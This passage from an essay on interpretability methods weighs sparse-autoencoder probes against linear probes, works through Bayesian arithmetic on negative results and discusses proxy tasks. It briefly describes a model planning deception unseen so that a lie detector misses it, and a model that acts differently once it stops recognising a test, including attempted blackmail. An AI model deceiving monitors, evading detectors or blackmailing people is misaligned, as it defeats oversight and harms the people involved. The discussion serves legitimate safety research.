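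The two positions are closer than they look. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on its purpose, since someone who wants to make a crude intervention needs less precision than someone who wants a guarantee. *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes causal abstraction, a theory in which a simple causal model can be a faithful simplification of a more detailed one. Under this theory, a network can have several good explanations at different levels of detail, but an explanation at any level can still be wrong.

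### What a lost comparison can mean

An explanation that fails to help with a task may be false, or it may be true but irrelevant to the task. Smith and colleagues faced this problem after their sparse probes performed worse than a dense probe at detecting harmful intent. They had assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, each with its own latent or small group of latents. They listed four ways this could have gone wrong.

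| Possible cause of the loss | Could the latents still be accurate? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts | Yes, even perfect | None from better SAE training |
| The SAE learned the relevant concepts badly | No | Better training |
| The dictionary lacks some of the relevant concepts | Yes, but incomplete | Better training |
| Latents represent spurious cues as well as they represent the true signal | Yes | Removing the latents for spurious cues |

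If harmful intent isn't simple, they see two possibilities. SAEs may be a poor tool for safety work, because this is the sort of concept people want to detect. Or "harmful intent" may be a fuzzy category that depends on the labelers' values, in which case it is surprising that a linear probe did so well on prompts from other sources.

Other parts of their study give some support to the explanations that involve flaws in the SAE, since its reconstructions had lost relevant information and training it on chat data helped. Spurious cues seem a less likely cause, because the team had already removed the ones it found from the data. Smith and colleagues guess that several of the causes contributed.

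They didn't need to know the cause to conclude that their SAEs were the wrong tool for this task. But to show that SAE latents misrepresent the model, they would have to rule out explanations of the failure in which the latents are accurate, and this study can't do that.

The team also came to doubt its own prediction and said that, in hindsight, it was "a lot more confused" about whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. If it is unclear whether an ideal SAE should win, losing to a probe is weaker evidence against an SAE.

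### How far several losses should change someone's mind

Invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose a researcher thinks it is 50% likely that SAEs capture the concepts a model uses. If they do, the researcher expects an SAE probe to lose to a dense probe 60% of the time, because the dense probe is strong anyway. If they don't, the researcher expects it to lose 90% of the time. After one loss, the probability that SAEs capture the model's concepts is

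(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 40%

One loss should therefore change the researcher's mind only a little. Each loss multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. After four independent losses the odds are 16 to 81, or a probability of about 16%. Smith and colleagues described similar reasoning. They didn't think any single negative result was a strong reason to change their minds, but they were concerned by the scarcity of clear successes across probing, unlearning and steering.

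A win would be stronger evidence than a loss. Under the same assumptions, an SAE probe wins 40% of the time if SAEs capture the model's concepts and 10% of the time if they don't, so a win multiplies the odds that they do by four. One win after four losses would bring the probability back up to 44%. Goodfire's success with personal details may be such a win, though it is somewhat weaker evidence because the company is reporting on its own product.

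The result also depends on the 60% figure. If the researcher assumes that even an ideal SAE would lose 85% of the time, one loss lowers the probability only from 50% to 49%. Much of the disagreement about what the negative results show is about this number, which nobody has measured. The dense probe for harmful intent was so close to perfect that an SAE probe could hardly have won, whether or not its latents were accurate.

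The 16% figure also assumes that the four losses are independent, but several of the best-known comparisons used the same SAEs. The study of 113 datasets, the harmful-intent study and AxBench all relied on Gemma Scope, so a fault in that collection, such as too little chat or foreign-language text in its training data, would affect all three.

Suppose that SAEs can capture a model's concepts, but that any one collection has a 50% chance of being badly trained. A badly trained collection loses 90% of its comparisons and a well-trained one loses 30%, so the average is still 60%. The chance that one collection loses four times in a row is then

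0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.33

If SAEs can't capture the concepts, the chance of four losses is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The probability that SAEs can capture them therefore falls only to about 34%, not 16%. Testing the same collection on more tasks would never lower the probability much below a third, because repeated losses are mostly evidence that this collection is bad.

A failure is more informative if it recurs with different SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments on a Llama model, and Smith and colleagues also saw SAEs underperform after training their own on chat data. These results make it less plausible that a fault in one collection of SAEs caused the failures, but they don't rule out a fault that all current SAEs share. Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones.

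### Choosing tasks and baselines

Results on downstream tasks would be misleading if researchers had picked the tasks to suit one method. SAEs clearly outperformed other methods at suppressing regular expressions, but these are easy to recognize, so the result is a poor guide to how SAEs would do with deception. Smith and colleagues describe their position as having a hammer and looking for a nail. One success may not carry over to tasks that weren't chosen to suit the method, and one failure may come from a task that didn't suit it. Even several successes might not justify the cost of training SAEs.

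A strong baseline can also change what a result means. After the auditing game, Marks distinguished between the lesson that a task may be easier than it looked and the lesson that interpretability may outperform baselines less often than researchers had believed.

In the harmful-intent study, a plain linear probe was enough for a task that had seemed complex, which supports two lessons. An easy task is unlikely to show the benefits of an explanation, so researchers who learn that a task was easy should move to a harder one. If baselines keep performing well on tasks that experts had called hard, researchers should also lower their estimate of how often interpretability will be needed. Neither lesson makes the explanation less likely to be true.

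### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Google DeepMind's interpretability team acknowledges that this applies to proxy tasks. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now" in its reasoning. Suppose 95 of the 100 lies in a benchmark come with an admission. The detector will catch those 95, and developers who keep improving it against the benchmark will make it better at spotting admissions. A model that plans its deception without writing it down would evade the detector every time.

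The team advises researchers to keep asking how their proxy could diverge from the real goal, to test on data from a different distribution, and to replace a proxy that no longer tracks the goal. This is sensible, but someone has to notice the problem first. For deception, that means collecting lies without admissions and knowing that they are lies, and such examples are scarce. An explanation showing that the detector responds to admissions would help even if it didn't improve the detector's score, because developers would then know which lies it would miss.

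Another safeguard is to keep what researchers optimize separate from what they measure. When Jack Lindsey's team steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against recognizing tests, the team could legitimately search for vectors that reduced this recognition, but not for vectors that increased bad behaviour, because the rate of bad behaviour was what the team wanted to learn. Reducing what the model said about tests wasn't enough. Several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test but didn't lead it to attempt blackmail, so the team had to investigate further.

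DeepMind's researchers note that the vector that did increase misbehaviour might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case adding it could have caused the behaviour instead of revealing it. They don't think this happened. Steering in random directions wouldn't rule it out, since a random direction is unlikely to contain those concepts. A more direct check would be to apply the vector where the model already takes the situation to be real and see whether misbehaviour increases there too.

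Measures of understanding are just as vulnerable to Goodhart's law. Researchers who optimized reconstruction error learned little about whether sparse autoencoders were useful, and Drori found that searching for the smallest circuit could produce one that misrepresented the model.

### Predicting what an intervention will do

The DeepMind team also suggests tasks that test understanding directly. A researcher who claims to understand something about a model should use the claim to predict the effect of an intervention, and then carry out the intervention. The intervention can be a small change to a prompt, an input designed to fool the model, or a change to its activations.

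This is close to Woodward's account, but it also requires researchers to make the prediction in advance. It partly answers the objection from Ptolemy, unless the prediction would probably have come true anyway. Suppose a researcher thinks an explanation is 50% likely to be right, and that its prediction has a 90% chance of coming true if it is. If the prediction would have an 80% chance of coming true even if the explanation were wrong, its success raises the probability that the explanation is right only to 53%. If that chance were 20% instead, success would raise the probability to 82%.

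The search that misled researchers about GPT-2's MLP layer produced the weaker kind of evidence. It looked for any direction that changed the model's answer, so it was unsurprising that the direction it found did so. The DeepMind team contrasts this kind of search with a project that used SAEs to study why models invent facts. Researchers on that project noticed latents that seemed to be active when a model recognized the person or thing in a question, and predicted that steering with them would change whether the model answered. Steering did change this, and could make the model invent answers it would otherwise have declined to give, or say "I don't know" to simple questions. The team says anyone could find a vector that interferes with "I don't know". This result was more interesting because the researchers had found the latents without reference to whether the model declined to answer.

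Another project tested an explanation by building a system based on it. Researchers compared a reasoning model, which works through problems at length, with the base model it came from. The two differed most at the beginnings of certain sentences, such as those starting with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders an earlier step. The researchers proposed that the base model could already backtrack but did not do so at the right times. They then had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Comparing the two models' scores could not have tested this explanation.

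Both sides can accept predictions about interventions as a test. Gao's team predicted that its model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and the prediction held. Gao's measures also test predictions of this kind, namely that a model will still work when researchers replace a neuron with its description or disable everything outside a circuit. Williams and colleagues add that behaviour can help identify a mechanism, because how a system fails in unusual cases can point to one algorithm rather than another. Researchers who study models only through their behaviour can therefore contribute to the same tests.

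When Karvonen and colleagues asked an agent to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, none of the interpretability tools they tested improved its predictions. But the agent could already read the prompt, so the experiment combined a test of understanding with a comparison against a baseline. A tool could accurately describe a model's activations and still add nothing to what the agent could work out from the prompt.

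The proposal leaves open which phenomena researchers should predict. DeepMind's team wants predictions about things that matter for safety, preferably in large models. Gao considers a confirmed prediction about how a tiny network counts brackets to be progress, because he expects the same methods to work on larger networks later. A better test can't settle that disagreement, which is partly about how much will carry over to future models.

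The two sides also differ over how much of a model an explanation has to cover. The DeepMind researchers think networks have some readable structure that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. They believe interpretability's successes have come from the readable part, and they are willing to leave the rest unexplained. A researcher can confirm many predictions about the readable part without learning whether the tail contains something dangerous. Someone who only wants to steer or monitor a model may accept that gap, but a guarantee would require the stricter tests on which Gao says every existing technique still scores zero.
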